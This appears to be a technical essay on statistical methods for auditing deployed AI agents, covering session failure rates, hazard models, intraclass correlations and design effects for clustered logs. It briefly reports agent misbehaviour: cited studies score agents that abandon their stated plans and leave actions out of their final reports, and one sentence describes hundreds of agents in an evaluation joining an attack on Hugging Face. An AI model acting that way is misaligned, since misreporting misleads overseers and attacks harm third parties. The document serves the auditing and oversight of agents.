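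The method found the exact step where the failure began in 82.5% of Flash runs but only 42.7% of τ-bench runs and 36.4% of Magentic-One runs, so it does worst where failures cascade the most. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it hadn't, but the method attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51. This kind of mistake doesn't change the session failure rate, because the session counts as failed wherever the error began, but it does matter to an auditor who wants to know which steps cause failures.

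Once the auditor knows how many failing steps a failed session has on average, there is no need for the compounding formula. If a session fails whenever it contains a failing step, then

session failure rate = step failure rate × mean steps per session / mean failing steps per failed session.

The session failure rate equals the step failure rate times the mean number of steps per session, divided by the mean number of failing steps per failed session. This holds for any mix of session lengths and any dependence between step failures. A step rate of 0.2% and a mean of 43.6 steps give 0.087 failing steps per session. If failed sessions average 1.3 failing steps, as in Flash, the session rate is 6.7%. If they average 6.7, as in Magentic-One, it is 1.3%. When repaired errors don't count toward session failure, the auditor should leave them out of both the step rate and the count per failed session.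 If only critical failures count, each failed session has exactly one, and the step rate is the session rate divided by the mean length.

The identity also holds between sessions and users. In the week with light and heavy users, there were 0.38 failed sessions per user and 1.47 per affected user. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of users affected, 26%.

### The constant-hazard model of agent success

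Research on long tasks uses the compounding formula with time in place of steps. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and compared their success with the time that people needed for the same work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant *hazard* fits these results well. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute given success so far, where a minute means a minute of human working time. A constant hazard gives each agent a half-life T, and

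success rate on a task of t minutes = 2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This could be because long tasks consist of many subtasks, each with the same independent risk of failure, and failing any of them fails the whole task. Under this model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

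He changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k. The hazard stays constant over the task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

The difference is large for tasks much shorter or longer than those an agent completes half the time. If the agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, a constant hazard implies that it succeeds on 93% of six-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. With k = 0.6, the figures are 84% and 20%.

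But a curve that looks like a falling hazard may only reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose the agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard half of the tasks and 4 hours on the easy half. It will succeed on 55% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would then predict 30% for two-hour tasks, but the agent will succeed on 38%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easy half. The same effect makes the compounding formula overstate the session failure rate when sessions differ in risk. Ord raised the possibility of such a mixture in a footnote to his first paper, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of the kinds fitted to METR's data can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

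Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 38%, the same as for one run of a two-hour task. A constant hazard within tasks produces this match, whatever the mixture. If the hazard fell during a task, two successes would be as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long. If the hazard rose, that longer task would be less than twice as long.

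The test finds no evidence in METR's data that hazards fall within tasks for any model. It suggests a rising hazard for the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release, but the later release supports this less well. There, three of the five strong models that allowed the most careful comparison showed a rising hazard, and none of ten models did when Zhao used only tasks with directly measured human times. The analysis also assumes that repeated runs are independent given the task and that difficulty varies equally among short and long tasks. Neither assumption can be confirmed from the data. A rising hazard might mean that errors build up as the agent works, or only that difficulty grows faster than human working time.

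The constant-hazard model is still a reasonable first guess about what happens within a task, but it poorly predicts the average success rate across a mixed set of tasks, which is what an auditor usually needs. Measuring the failure rate of long sessions directly is safer than extrapolating it from short ones, especially since METR's tasks are benchmark problems measured by how many minutes they take a human, not deployed sessions measured in steps.

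### Trends when sessions get longer

A session failure rate can rise without any step becoming less reliable if sessions get longer. At a failure rate of 0.2% per tool call, doubling the length of a session from 43.6 to 87.2 calls raises its chance of failing from 8.4% to 16%. Liu and colleagues found smaller changes within each week, with averages of 23 to 29 tool calls per session on weekdays and 28 to 34 on weekends. At the same 0.2%, the midpoints of these ranges give session failure rates of about 5.1% on weekdays and 6.0% on weekends, so the agent would appear to get worse on a dashboard every weekend.

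Longer sessions do not always raise the session failure rate. Suppose sessions grow from 30 to 45 steps while the step failure rate stays at 0.2%. If failed sessions average 1.2 failing steps both before and after, the session failure rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. But if the extra steps are mostly repeated attempts at something that keeps failing, the average might rise from 1.2 to 1.8, and the session failure rate would stay at 5%. An auditor who reports a trend in the session failure rate should therefore also publish the step failure rate, the mean session length and the mean number of failing steps per failed session, so readers can see which changed.

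Session length is partly a result of failure, so comparing sessions of similar length can mislead. *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, found that failed runs averaged more tool calls than successful ones for every agent except Claude 4.7, which averaged 69 in both. Claude 4.6 averaged 46 calls in successful runs and 60 in failed ones, and Gemini 3.1 averaged 66 and 115. If a new release tries for longer before giving up, its failed sessions move into the long group, and the failure rate among short sessions falls even if just as many users end up with broken code. Grouping sessions by something settled before the agent starts, such as the type of request, avoids this.

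## Measuring how alike failures are within a session, user or organization

In the example week with light and heavy users, we assumed that each user's sessions fail independently of one another. The intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, measures how far real sessions depart from that assumption.

Suppose a share p of all sessions fail, and the auditor picks two sessions of the same user at random. The ICC is the correlation between their outcomes, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

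ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

A little algebra turns this into a difference between two probabilities:

ρ = P(one fails, given that the other failed) − P(one fails, given that the other succeeded).

If p is 10% and ρ is 0.1, a user's session fails 19% of the time when another of that user's sessions failed, and 9% of the time when the other succeeded. If ρ is 0, both figures are 10%, so the outcome of one session doesn't help predict the outcome of another. If ρ is 1, the figures are 100% and 0%. Every session then fails for one user in ten and none fail for the rest, so reviewing a second session from the same user adds no information.

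The ICC is also a share of variance. Let user i's sessions fail with probability pᵢ, independently given that probability. Then

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (p(1 − p)),

where the denominator is the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.1, users' failure rates have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points.

Rules of thumb for "low" and "high" ICCs don't apply to audits. *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* repeats a common scale on which anything below 0.50 is low. But if an auditor reads 40 sessions from each user, an ICC of 0.05 nearly triples the variance of the estimated failure rate.

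### Estimating the ICC from reviewed sessions

The usual estimator comes from the analysis of variance. Take k users with n reviewed sessions each, and let p̂ᵢ be the share of user i's sessions that failed and p̂ the share overall. The auditor computes how much users differ from each other (MSB) and how much sessions differ within users (MSW):

MSB = n Σ(p̂ᵢ − p̂)² / (k − 1)

MSW = n Σp̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) / (k(n − 1))

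ρ̂ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (n − 1)MSW).

Suppose reviewers read 10 sessions from each of 20 users. Twelve users have no failures, four have one each, two have three each and two have five each, which makes 20 failures in 200 sessions. MSB is 0.274 and MSW is 0.071, so ρ̂ is 0.22.

Subtracting MSW matters because users' observed rates differ by chance even if their true rates are identical. If the observed differences are smaller than chance alone would produce, the estimate is negative, and auditors usually set it to zero. When users have different numbers of sessions, n in the last formula becomes (N − Σnᵢ²/N) / (k − 1), where N is the total number of sessions.

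The *beta-binomial model* is an alternative that copes easily with unequal numbers. It assumes that users' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that each user's sessions then fail independently with that user's probability. The mean failure rate is α / (α + β), and

ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1).

Simulation studies often use this model because, as *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* notes, it can be written directly in terms of the mean rate and the ICC. It also corrects the user failure rates from the example week. With a session failure rate of 10% and ρ = 0.1 (so α = 0.9 and β = 8.1), the share of heavy users with at least one failure in 20 sessions drops from 88% to 67%. For light users, who have two sessions, it drops from 19% to 18%, and for all users combined, from 26% to 23%.

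### Separate variances for organizations, users and sessions

A user's sessions may be alike because of the user or because of the company the user works for. A nested model separates the two by writing each session's outcome as the overall rate plus a deviation for the organization, a deviation for the user within it and a remainder for the session. If these have variances σ²ₒ, σ²ᵤ and σ²ₛ, then

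correlation between two sessions of one user = (σ²ₒ + σ²ᵤ) / (σ²ₒ + σ²ᵤ + σ²ₛ)

correlation between sessions of two users in one organization = σ²ₒ / (σ²ₒ + σ²ᵤ + σ²ₛ).

At a failure rate of 10%, the total variance is 0.09. If 0.0045 of it lies between organizations and 0.009 between users within them, two sessions from the same user have a correlation of 0.15, and sessions from two different users in the same organization have a correlation of 0.05. Auditing steps requires a fourth variance component, for steps within a session. Two steps in the same session share the organization, user and session components.

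The model can estimate user and organization variances separately only if many organizations have several users in the sample. With one user per organization, it can estimate only the sum of the two variances.

### ICCs on the logistic scale

Researchers often analyze yes-or-no outcomes with a logistic mixed model, and the software may print an ICC that looks ready to use. That ICC describes an unobserved continuous propensity to fail, and its formula is

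σ²_b / (σ²_b + π²/3),

where σ²_b is the variance between clusters on the log-odds scale and π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance of the logistic distribution. Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, warn against putting this value into the design-effect formula, which needs the correlation between the outcomes themselves. The mistake is easy to make, since *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* lists the logistic formula as the common estimator for binary outcomes.

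An ICC on the logistic scale can be much larger than the ICC on the scale of the outcomes, especially when failures are rare. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports a logistic-scale ICC of 0.26 for whether a repository rejects an agent's pull request. Assuming normally distributed differences between clusters, this converts to an outcome-scale ICC of about 0.19 if half of outcomes are failures, 0.11 if a tenth are, and 0.02 if one in a hundred is. An auditor who used 0.26 for a rare failure would greatly underestimate how informative the sample is.

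Martin and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting an ordinary linear mixed model to the zeros and ones, which gives the right ICC directly. Analysis-of-variance and beta-binomial estimates are also on the right scale.

### What makes failures alike

Within a session, one early error can spoil many later steps. Sessions in the same repository often share written instructions as well as code and tools. Russo found a file that tells agents how to work in the project, such as AGENTS.md, in 169 of 316 repositories. A misleading line in such a file can affect every session that loads it.

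A user's habits can also make their tasks alike. Someone who works on the same old billing system every day, for example, keeps giving the agent the same kind of problem.

Unresolved faults can cause similar failures in sessions that are close in time. In one session that Tang and colleagues describe, the agent joined two commands with &&, which the user's version of PowerShell doesn't accept. The agent corrected itself after the user pasted in the error, but it may not remember the correction in the next session. Among pairs of adjacent sessions that both contained misalignment, execution errors such as malformed commands were 4.1 times as likely as usual in the second session if the first also had them. For faulty code, the figure was 1.6.

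A fault in the model itself, however, affects every cluster at once. If a new model version raises the failure rate from 5% to 10% for every user, users still don't differ from one another, and the ICC within that version stays at zero. Reading sessions from more users won't average the fault away, because every session shares it. The audit's interval therefore applies only to the model versions it covers. Comparing organizations that use different models may expose such a fault, but not always. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, particularly when they share a developer or base architecture.

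Agents can also fail together in a single event. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined one attack on the company Hugging Face, so their failures were not separate observations.

### A rough value from adjacent sessions

Tang and colleagues' data from real use allow a first estimate of the correlation between adjacent sessions in the same repository. The probability of misalignment in a session was 0.519 if the previous session had misalignment and 0.336 if it did not. The difference, 0.183, equals the correlation if the process is *stationary*, meaning that the misalignment rate and the dependence between sessions stay the same over time.

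The same assumption implies that 41% of sessions contain misalignment (0.336 / (1 − 0.183)). Sessions average 0.78 episodes overall, so a misaligned session would average about 1.9, which is plausible.

The 0.183 correlation is between consecutive sessions, whereas an ICC averages over all pairs of sessions in a repository, however far apart. If the correlation comes only from constant differences between repositories, every pair has the same correlation and the ICC is 0.183. If each session depends only on the one before, the correlation drops to 0.033 for sessions two apart and 0.006 for sessions three apart. The ICC is then 0.04 in a repository with 10 sessions and 0.01 in one with 40.

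The truth is probably somewhere in between. Martin and colleagues found partial fading in a very different setting, the blood sugar of diabetes patients at 430 British general practices. Measurements from two patients of the same practice had a correlation of 0.035 if taken in the same year and 0.019 if taken in different years.

Part of the 0.183 also comes from features of the dataset that many audits would not share. The sessions span more than a year and a half, and the misalignment rate per turn fell over most of that time. Adjacent sessions usually have similar dates, so they are more alike than two sessions drawn from the whole period. They also probably tend to use the same tool, and rates differ between editor and terminal sessions. An audit of one product in one month would have little of either effect. The repositories with the most sessions also contribute the most pairs, so the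 figure mainly reflects heavily used repositories.

Finally, because the study relies on developers' complaints, the correlation partly reflects how readily each developer complains. People differ a lot in this. In an experiment with a chatbot, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that willingness to agree with a wrong answer varied about five times as much between participants as between questions (variances of 2.02 and 0.40). The most common type of session in *SWE-chat* involves an "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. If the same developers nitpick across sessions, their repositories will show persistent misalignment even where the agent works no worse than elsewhere.

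An auditor could remove much of this uncertainty by using the study's public labels and metadata to calculate the correlation between sessions further apart, within one tool and a short period. The result would still depend on complaints.

### Published ICCs for agents

Nobody seems to have published an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for deployed agents' yes-or-no failures, grouped by user or by company. The closest values are for outcomes grouped by repository.

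In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analyzed 5,851 sessions from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, covering 205 repositories. They scored how far each agent departed from its stated plan, how many of its actions were missing from its final report, and whether the report resembled the plan more than the work. Russo studied about 26,000 agent pull requests in about 400 public repositories.

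The best-known ICCs for agents come from benchmarks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had agents answer each question 64 times. They ran two models on all 165 questions of GAIA, which tests reasoning with tools, and eight models on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents.

| Source | Outcome | Cluster | ICC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
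| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Departure from the plan | Repository | 0.155 |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions missing from the report | Repository | 0.082 |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Report closer to plan than to work | Repository | 0.153 |
| Russo | Time until a pull request is closed | Repository | 0.39 (0.50 unadjusted) |
| Russo | Pull request rejected | Repository | 0.26 (logistic scale) |
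| Mustahsan and colleagues | Correct answer on GAIA | Question | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | Correct answer on FRAMES | Question | 0.50 to 0.74 |

None of these can be used directly in an audit plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's scores are graded, and converting graded scores to pass or fail changes their ICC. For example, when Martin and colleagues split blood sugar readings at a threshold, the ICC fell from 0.032 to 0.026.

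Russo's value of 0.39 is adjusted for the size of the change, the agent and other features. For a raw overall rate, an unadjusted figure, such as the 0.50, is more relevant. However, waiting time is not a failure, and a maintainer may reject a pull request for reasons unrelated to its quality. Russo also found that repositories differ more in how often they reject agents' pull requests than in how often they reject people's (logistic ICCs of 0.27 and 0.13 in the same repositories), so ICCs from older studies of human programmers may be too low for agents.

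*VeeReview* (2026), another study of agents' pull requests, reports that its intervals would have been 1.8 to 7.3 times too narrow if calculated without accounting for repositories. It does not report the correlation itself.

The benchmark ICCs are the highest in the table, but they measure how alike repeated attempts at the same question are. A high value means that the agent nearly always gets some questions right and nearly always gets others wrong. One user's sessions usually involve different tasks, and they are alike only as far as the tasks, code and habits behind them are alike. I therefore expect a much lower ICC by user, unless the user runs the same job repeatedly. Mustahsan and colleagues read a high ICC in a benchmark as consistency, which is desirable, but in an audit a high ICC makes each additional session from the same cluster less informative.

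*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an agent that always fails on the same tasks with one that fails unpredictably at the same overall rate. People can learn to do the first agent's failed tasks themselves, but they can't plan around the second agent's failures. When each task is run repeatedly, the ICC by task is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second. The ICC by user could still be 0 for both. If the tasks the first agent always fails are spread evenly across users, no user has more failures than chance would produce. The first agent's ICC by user rises only if some users' work contains more of those tasks.

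Repeated verdicts from a judge model are also correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found ICCs of 0.50 to 0.93 between a model's ratings of the same item, so ten ratings provided only as much information as one or two independent ones. These ICCs measure how consistently the judge rates an item, not how alike a user's sessions are.

The benchmark study's formula is also risky to copy. It uses the variance of the question averages as the variance between questions, without subtracting the chance variation in those averages. The omission hardly matters with 64 runs per question, but it probably helps explain why GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest GAIA questions was 0.43 with two runs and 0.30 with 64. With two sessions per user, the median for a week in the Copilot data, the formula would give an ICC of about 0.33 even if there were no clustering.

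### Getting a value from a pilot sample

Because published values are so scarce, an auditor should estimate the ICC from a pilot sample of the agent's own logs, with the same definition of failure as the main audit. For k users with n sessions each, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

(1 − ρ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) √(2 / (n(n − 1)(k − 1))).

In the earlier example with 20 users and 10 sessions each, this gives a standard error of 0.08. The estimate of 0.22 therefore has an interval from about 0.06 to 0.38, and the two ends would lead to very different audit plans.

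The precision of the estimate of ρ depends on how the auditor divides the sessions among users. If ρ is 0.1, a pilot of 200 sessions gives a standard error of 0.10 with 100 users and two sessions each, but about 0.06 with 40 users and five each or 20 users and ten each. I would choose 40 users, because a sample of 20 can easily miss an unusual group. Many users run fewer than five sessions a week, so the pilot may have to cover a month, and it will still provide little information about people who rarely use the agent.

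ICCs by organization are harder to estimate because a pilot rarely includes many organizations. With five organizations, 40 sessions from each and a true ICC of 0.05, the standard error is also 0.05. Estimates can be imprecise even with many clusters. Russo's ICC of 0.39, from 392 repositories, has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.52, and removing a single repository lowers the estimate to 0.31.

The standard error formula assumes normally distributed outcomes, so it understates the uncertainty in the ICC when failures are rare. With few failures, the estimate depends heavily on whether one user happens to have two or three of them. Suppose a pilot covers 50 users with 10 sessions each, and five sessions fail. If the failures belong to five different users, the estimated ICC is slightly below zero. If two of them belong to the same user, it is 0.04, and if three do, it is 0.13.

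A larger pilot labeled by a model can help, because the model can read thousands of sessions, but its random mistakes lower the measured correlation. Suppose 10% of sessions fail with an ICC of 0.1, and the model catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good sessions. The ICC of its labels would be just under 0.05, so the auditor has to correct for the model's error rates before using the estimate to plan an audit with more accurate reviewers.

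Borrowing an ICC from a more common failure is less reliable. The same spread between users on the logistic scale gives a smaller ICC for a rarer failure, but a rare failure caused by one broken tool at one company may be far more concentrated than common ones. For rare failures, the auditor should plan with several ICCs, including one near the top of the plausible range. For session failures grouped by repository, 0.05 to 0.2 seems a sensible starting range, given the figures from Tang and colleagues and from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich.

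## How clustering changes the precision of a failure rate

An auditor who has estimated ρ can work out how much precision a clustered sample loses. Say the auditor draws k users at random and reads m sessions from each, which makes n = km sessions. Each session's outcome has a variance of p(1 − p), or σ² for short. Two sessions of the same user have a covariance of ρσ², and sessions of different users have none. Every session shares its user with m − 1 others, so

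variance of the number of failures = nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²

variance of the failure rate = (σ² / n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first factor, σ²/n, is the variance under a simple random sample. The second is the *design effect*, often called Kish's design effect after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, which is the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise:

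effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With one session per user, the design effect is 1 and clustering doesn't reduce precision. If ρ is 1, the design effect is m, and the estimate is only as precise as one based on a single session from each user.

The formula works at any level of the log. An auditor who reads 400 whole sessions of 50 steps each has 20,000 steps, but if steps in the same session have a correlation of 0.1, the estimated failure rate is only as precise as one from about 3,400 independent steps.

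### Margins for 2,000 sessions

The table shows the 95% margin of error for a failure rate of 10%, estimated from 2,000 sessions. The two values of ρ are near the ends of the range that seemed sensible for repositories. The higher value is also the correlation between adjacent sessions in the data from Tang and colleagues.

| Sessions per user | Users | Margin at ρ = 0.05 | Margin at ρ = 0.18 | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.05 / 0.18) |
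| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,000 | ±1.3 points | ±1.3 points | 2,000 / 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | ±1.3 | ±1.4 | 1,905 / 1,695 |
| 10 | 200 | ±1.6 | ±2.1 | 1,379 / 763 |
| 100 | 20 | ±3.2 | ±5.7 | 336 / 106 |

The first row is the same as for a simple random sample. In the last row, reviewers read the same number of sessions, but at ρ = 0.18 the interval runs from 4.3% to 15.7%. An auditor who ignored the clustering would report ±1.3 points, and that interval would contain the true rate only about 35% of the time.

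The margin in the last row is still slightly too narrow after the correction, because the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small for only 20 users. The t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom gives a more suitable multiplier of 2.09, which widens the margin from ±5.7 to ±6.1.

### The most that one user's sessions can tell

Reading more sessions from the same user soon stops helping. The effective number of observations from one user is

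m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

A cluster of m observations with intraclass correlation ρ carries as much information about the overall failure rate as 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) independent observations. As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks toward zero, so this effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 20 at ρ = 0.05 and 5.6 at ρ = 0.18. At ρ = 0.18, ten sessions from one user have an effective sample size of 3.8, and a hundred have 5.3. The extra ninety sessions make the estimate of that user's own failure rate more precise, but they don't show how typical the user is.

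The same limit applies to the whole audit. However many sessions reviewers read from 20 users, at ρ = 0.18 the sample is equivalent to at most about 111 independent observations (20/0.18), so the margin for a 10% failure rate can't fall below about ±5.6 points.

The limit is easiest to see where ρ is high, as in repeated ratings by a language model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, seven models judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, and each model rated each item ten times. On the part of the benchmark where half the answers were correct, ten ratings of one item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were least correlated, the formula predicts that going from ten ratings to twenty with the standard prompt would raise the figure only from 1.81 to 1.89, and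 that no number of ratings would take it past 1.99. Across all the settings in the study, treating the ten ratings as independent would typically make the standard error 2.7 times too small.

### Users with different numbers of sessions

If users contribute different numbers of sessions, m in the design effect becomes

Σmᵢ² / Σmᵢ,

where mᵢ is the number of sessions from user i. This is the average cluster size as seen from a randomly chosen session, and it equals the ordinary mean times 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean.

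In the example week with 900 light users and 100 heavy users, the mean is 3.8 sessions per user, but Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ is 43,600/3,800, or about 11.5. At ρ = 0.1, the second figure gives a design effect of 2.0. An auditor who used the ordinary mean would get 1.3 and overstate the effective sample size by 60%.

Clustering can also reverse which rate is more precise. Suppose the auditor reads all 3,800 sessions and treats them as a sample of what such users experience. At ρ = 0, the margin is ±1.0 points for the pooled session rate and ±1.3 for the average over users. At ρ = 0.18, it is ±1.6 for the pooled rate and ±1.4 for the average. The pooled rate loses more precision because it gives most of its weight to heavy users, whose sessions become more alike as ρ rises. In this example, the average over users is more precise once ρ exceeds about 0.09.

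### Users within organizations

Sessions of different users in the same organization may be correlated too. If the auditor draws organizations, then u users from each and m sessions from each user, a session has m − 1 companions from the same user and (u − 1)m from that user's colleagues. The design effect is therefore

1 + (m − 1)ρᵤ + (u − 1)mρₒ,

where ρᵤ is the correlation between two sessions of one user and ρₒ is the correlation between sessions of two users in one organization. With the values from the earlier example of a nested model, ρᵤ = 0.15 and ρₒ = 0.05, several ways of collecting 2,000 sessions compare as follows.

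| Organizations | Users per organization | Sessions per user | Design effect | Margin at a 10% failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 6.85 | ±3.4 points |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 2.85 | ±2.2 |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 2.35 | ±2.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 1.45 | ±1.6 |

In the first row, the correlation between colleagues' sessions is a third of the correlation between sessions from the same user. It still adds more to the design effect (4.5 compared with 1.35) because, for each session, the sample contains 90 sessions from colleagues and only 9 others from the same user. An auditor who corrected for users but not for organizations would report ±2.0 points instead of ±3.4.

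When clusters differ in size, let Mᵤ be Σm²/Σm over users and Mₒ the same quantity over organizations. The design effect is then 1 + (Mᵤ − 1)ρᵤ + (Mₒ − Mᵤ)ρₒ.

### When one cluster dominates

Because the formula squares cluster sizes, one very large cluster can outweigh hundreds of small ones. Entire.io's own repository accounts for 16% of the nearly 18,000 sessions in *SWE-chat*, or about 2,880. A researcher who uses the dataset to estimate a failure rate for open-source projects in general treats its 707 repositories as a sample of those projects. In that case, Entire.io's repository alone contributes 2,880²/18,000, or about 461, to Σm²/Σm.

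Even if each remaining session came from a different repository, the effective sample size would be only about 750 at ρ = 0.05 and 215 at ρ = 0.18. Spreading those sessions evenly over the other 706 repositories lowers these figures to about 720 and 207, and a less even spread would lower them further.

Collecting more sessions in the same proportions would barely help. If one cluster supplies a share s of the sessions, the effective sample size can't exceed 1/(s²ρ), however many sessions are collected. For a share of 16%, the limit is 781 at ρ = 0.05 and 217 at ρ = 0.18.

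Leaving the repository out would discard 16% of the data but could raise the effective sample size to as much as 7,500 at ρ = 0.05, if the other repositories were equal in size. The gain would be smaller in practice because their sizes vary a lot, and the resulting failure rate would no longer describe Entire.io's own work. A sensible first check is to calculate the failure rate with and without the largest cluster. If the two rates differ noticeably, the auditor should publish both.

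Anthropic's report on coding expertise covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions each. If everyone contributed the same number of sessions, the design effect would be 1.04 at ρ = 0.05 and 1.13 at ρ = 0.18, which would widen the confidence intervals by about 2% and 6%. Clustering by person therefore reduces precision only slightly, unless a few people account for most of the sessions.

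The loss of precision depends on how few people account for the heavy use. If 1,000 people had run 100 sessions each, a quarter of the data, the design effect would be about 2.2 or 5.5. That would leave at least 70,000 effective observations, which is plenty for estimating an overall rate. But a single account with 16% of the sessions would reduce the effective sample size to about 780 at ρ = 0.05, almost the same as in *SWE-chat*, which has 22 times fewer sessions.

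A single company can also greatly increase the variance of the failure rate, even when no individual user does. Suppose one company's employees ran 5% of the 400,000 sessions, and the outcomes of different employees' sessions had a correlation of only 0.01. That company alone would raise the design effect to about 11.

### Clustered logs and clustered samples

A simple random sample of sessions is not a clustered sample, even when the log is clustered. If ten companies have equal numbers of sessions, and every session from one company fails while all the others succeed, the overall failure rate is 10% and the correlation within companies is as high as it can be. A simple random sample of 2,000 sessions will still include about 200 from the failing company, give or take 26, so the margin is the usual ±1.3 points. An auditor who instead draws two companies at random has an 80% chance of missing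 the failing one and estimating 0%, and a 20% chance of including it and estimating 50%.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, make the same point for economics, where analysts often adjust for clustering whenever doing so changes the standard error. They show that correlation within groups does not mean the adjustment is needed. If a researcher estimates a mean from a random sample of the population, the ordinary standard error is correct, and adjusting for clusters makes the confidence interval too wide.

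"When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?" describes sampling in two stages. Each cluster is chosen with probability q, and each unit within a chosen cluster is then sampled with probability p. If q is 1, every cluster is chosen and the sample is random, and if q is less than 1, the sample is clustered. The sample contains no information about q. A spreadsheet of 2,000 sessions from 200 users could have come from either design, so the audit report has to state whether the auditor drew sessions or users.

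An unnecessary clustering adjustment can make a standard error much too large. Abadie and colleagues estimated the association between college attendance and earnings for 2.6 million people in the US census, covering every state. Clustering by state made the standard error about 22 times the unclustered one. Their own method, which accounts for the inclusion of every state, made it about 3 times the unclustered one. These multiples come from a comparison of two groups of people, so they don't carry over to a simple failure rate.

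The right margin of error also depends on whether the auditor wants to describe the logged sessions or estimate how often the agent will fail for future users. Suppose a month's log holds 50,000 sessions from 500 equally active users, the failure rate is 10%, and ρ is 0.18. A random sample of 2,000 sessions estimates the log's failure rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. For future users, the margin grows to about 1.7 points, because the 500 users are themselves a sample and the 2,000 sessions include about four from each. Reading the entire log would remove the sampling error for that month, but the margin for future users would still be 1.1 points because the log covers only 500 users.

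Textbooks seem to disagree about when to cluster because they address different kinds of claims. The older approach in economics models each group's deviation as a random draw from a wider distribution, so it calls for clustering even when individuals are sampled at random. This approach suits claims about future users. Abadie and colleagues describe the finite population at hand, so their approach is the one to use for claims about the log. Claims about the future also assume that new users will resemble the old ones and that the agent will stay the same, and neither formula tests those assumptions.

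The distinction hardly matters when few sampled sessions share a user. Two thousand random sessions from the 3.2 million users in the Copilot data would almost all come from different people, so both margins would be about ±1.3 points, as long as no organization supplied a large share of them.

### Comparing two releases

A comparison between releases can require clustered standard errors even if the auditor draws sessions at random. If a company rolls out a new release to whole organizations at a time, a difference between the organizations can look like a difference between the releases. Abadie and colleagues show that analysts need clustered standard errors in such cases because the treatment is assigned by cluster.

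For example, suppose ten organizations get the new release and ten keep the old one, and the sample includes 100 sessions from each organization. With a 10% failure rate and a within-organization correlation of ρ = 0.05, the 95% margin of error for the difference between releases is ±6.4 percentage points, compared with ±2.6 if each session had been randomly assigned a release. Using both releases in every organization would recover most of the lost precision, because differences between organizations that affect both releases equally would cancel out.

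The gap between the releases may still vary by organization. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a benchmark, where every model answers the same questions. The study took the ten best models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and compared each with the next one down. For each pair, it calculated how many questions a test would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the observed one, at the usual 5% significance level.

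The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 percentage points apart. If questions were independent, 432 would be enough to separate the two models. But the gap varied by subject, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.036, and subjects averaged 859 questions each. The resulting design effect of 31.5 raised the required number to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains. Of the nine pairs of models, the test was too small to separate four if questions were treated as independent, and six after accounting for clustering.

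An ICC of 0.036 greatly reduces precision with 859 questions per subject, though it would have little effect with five. Most pairs had a much weaker correlation. Across all nine, the median ICC was 0.001 and the median design effect was 1.88.

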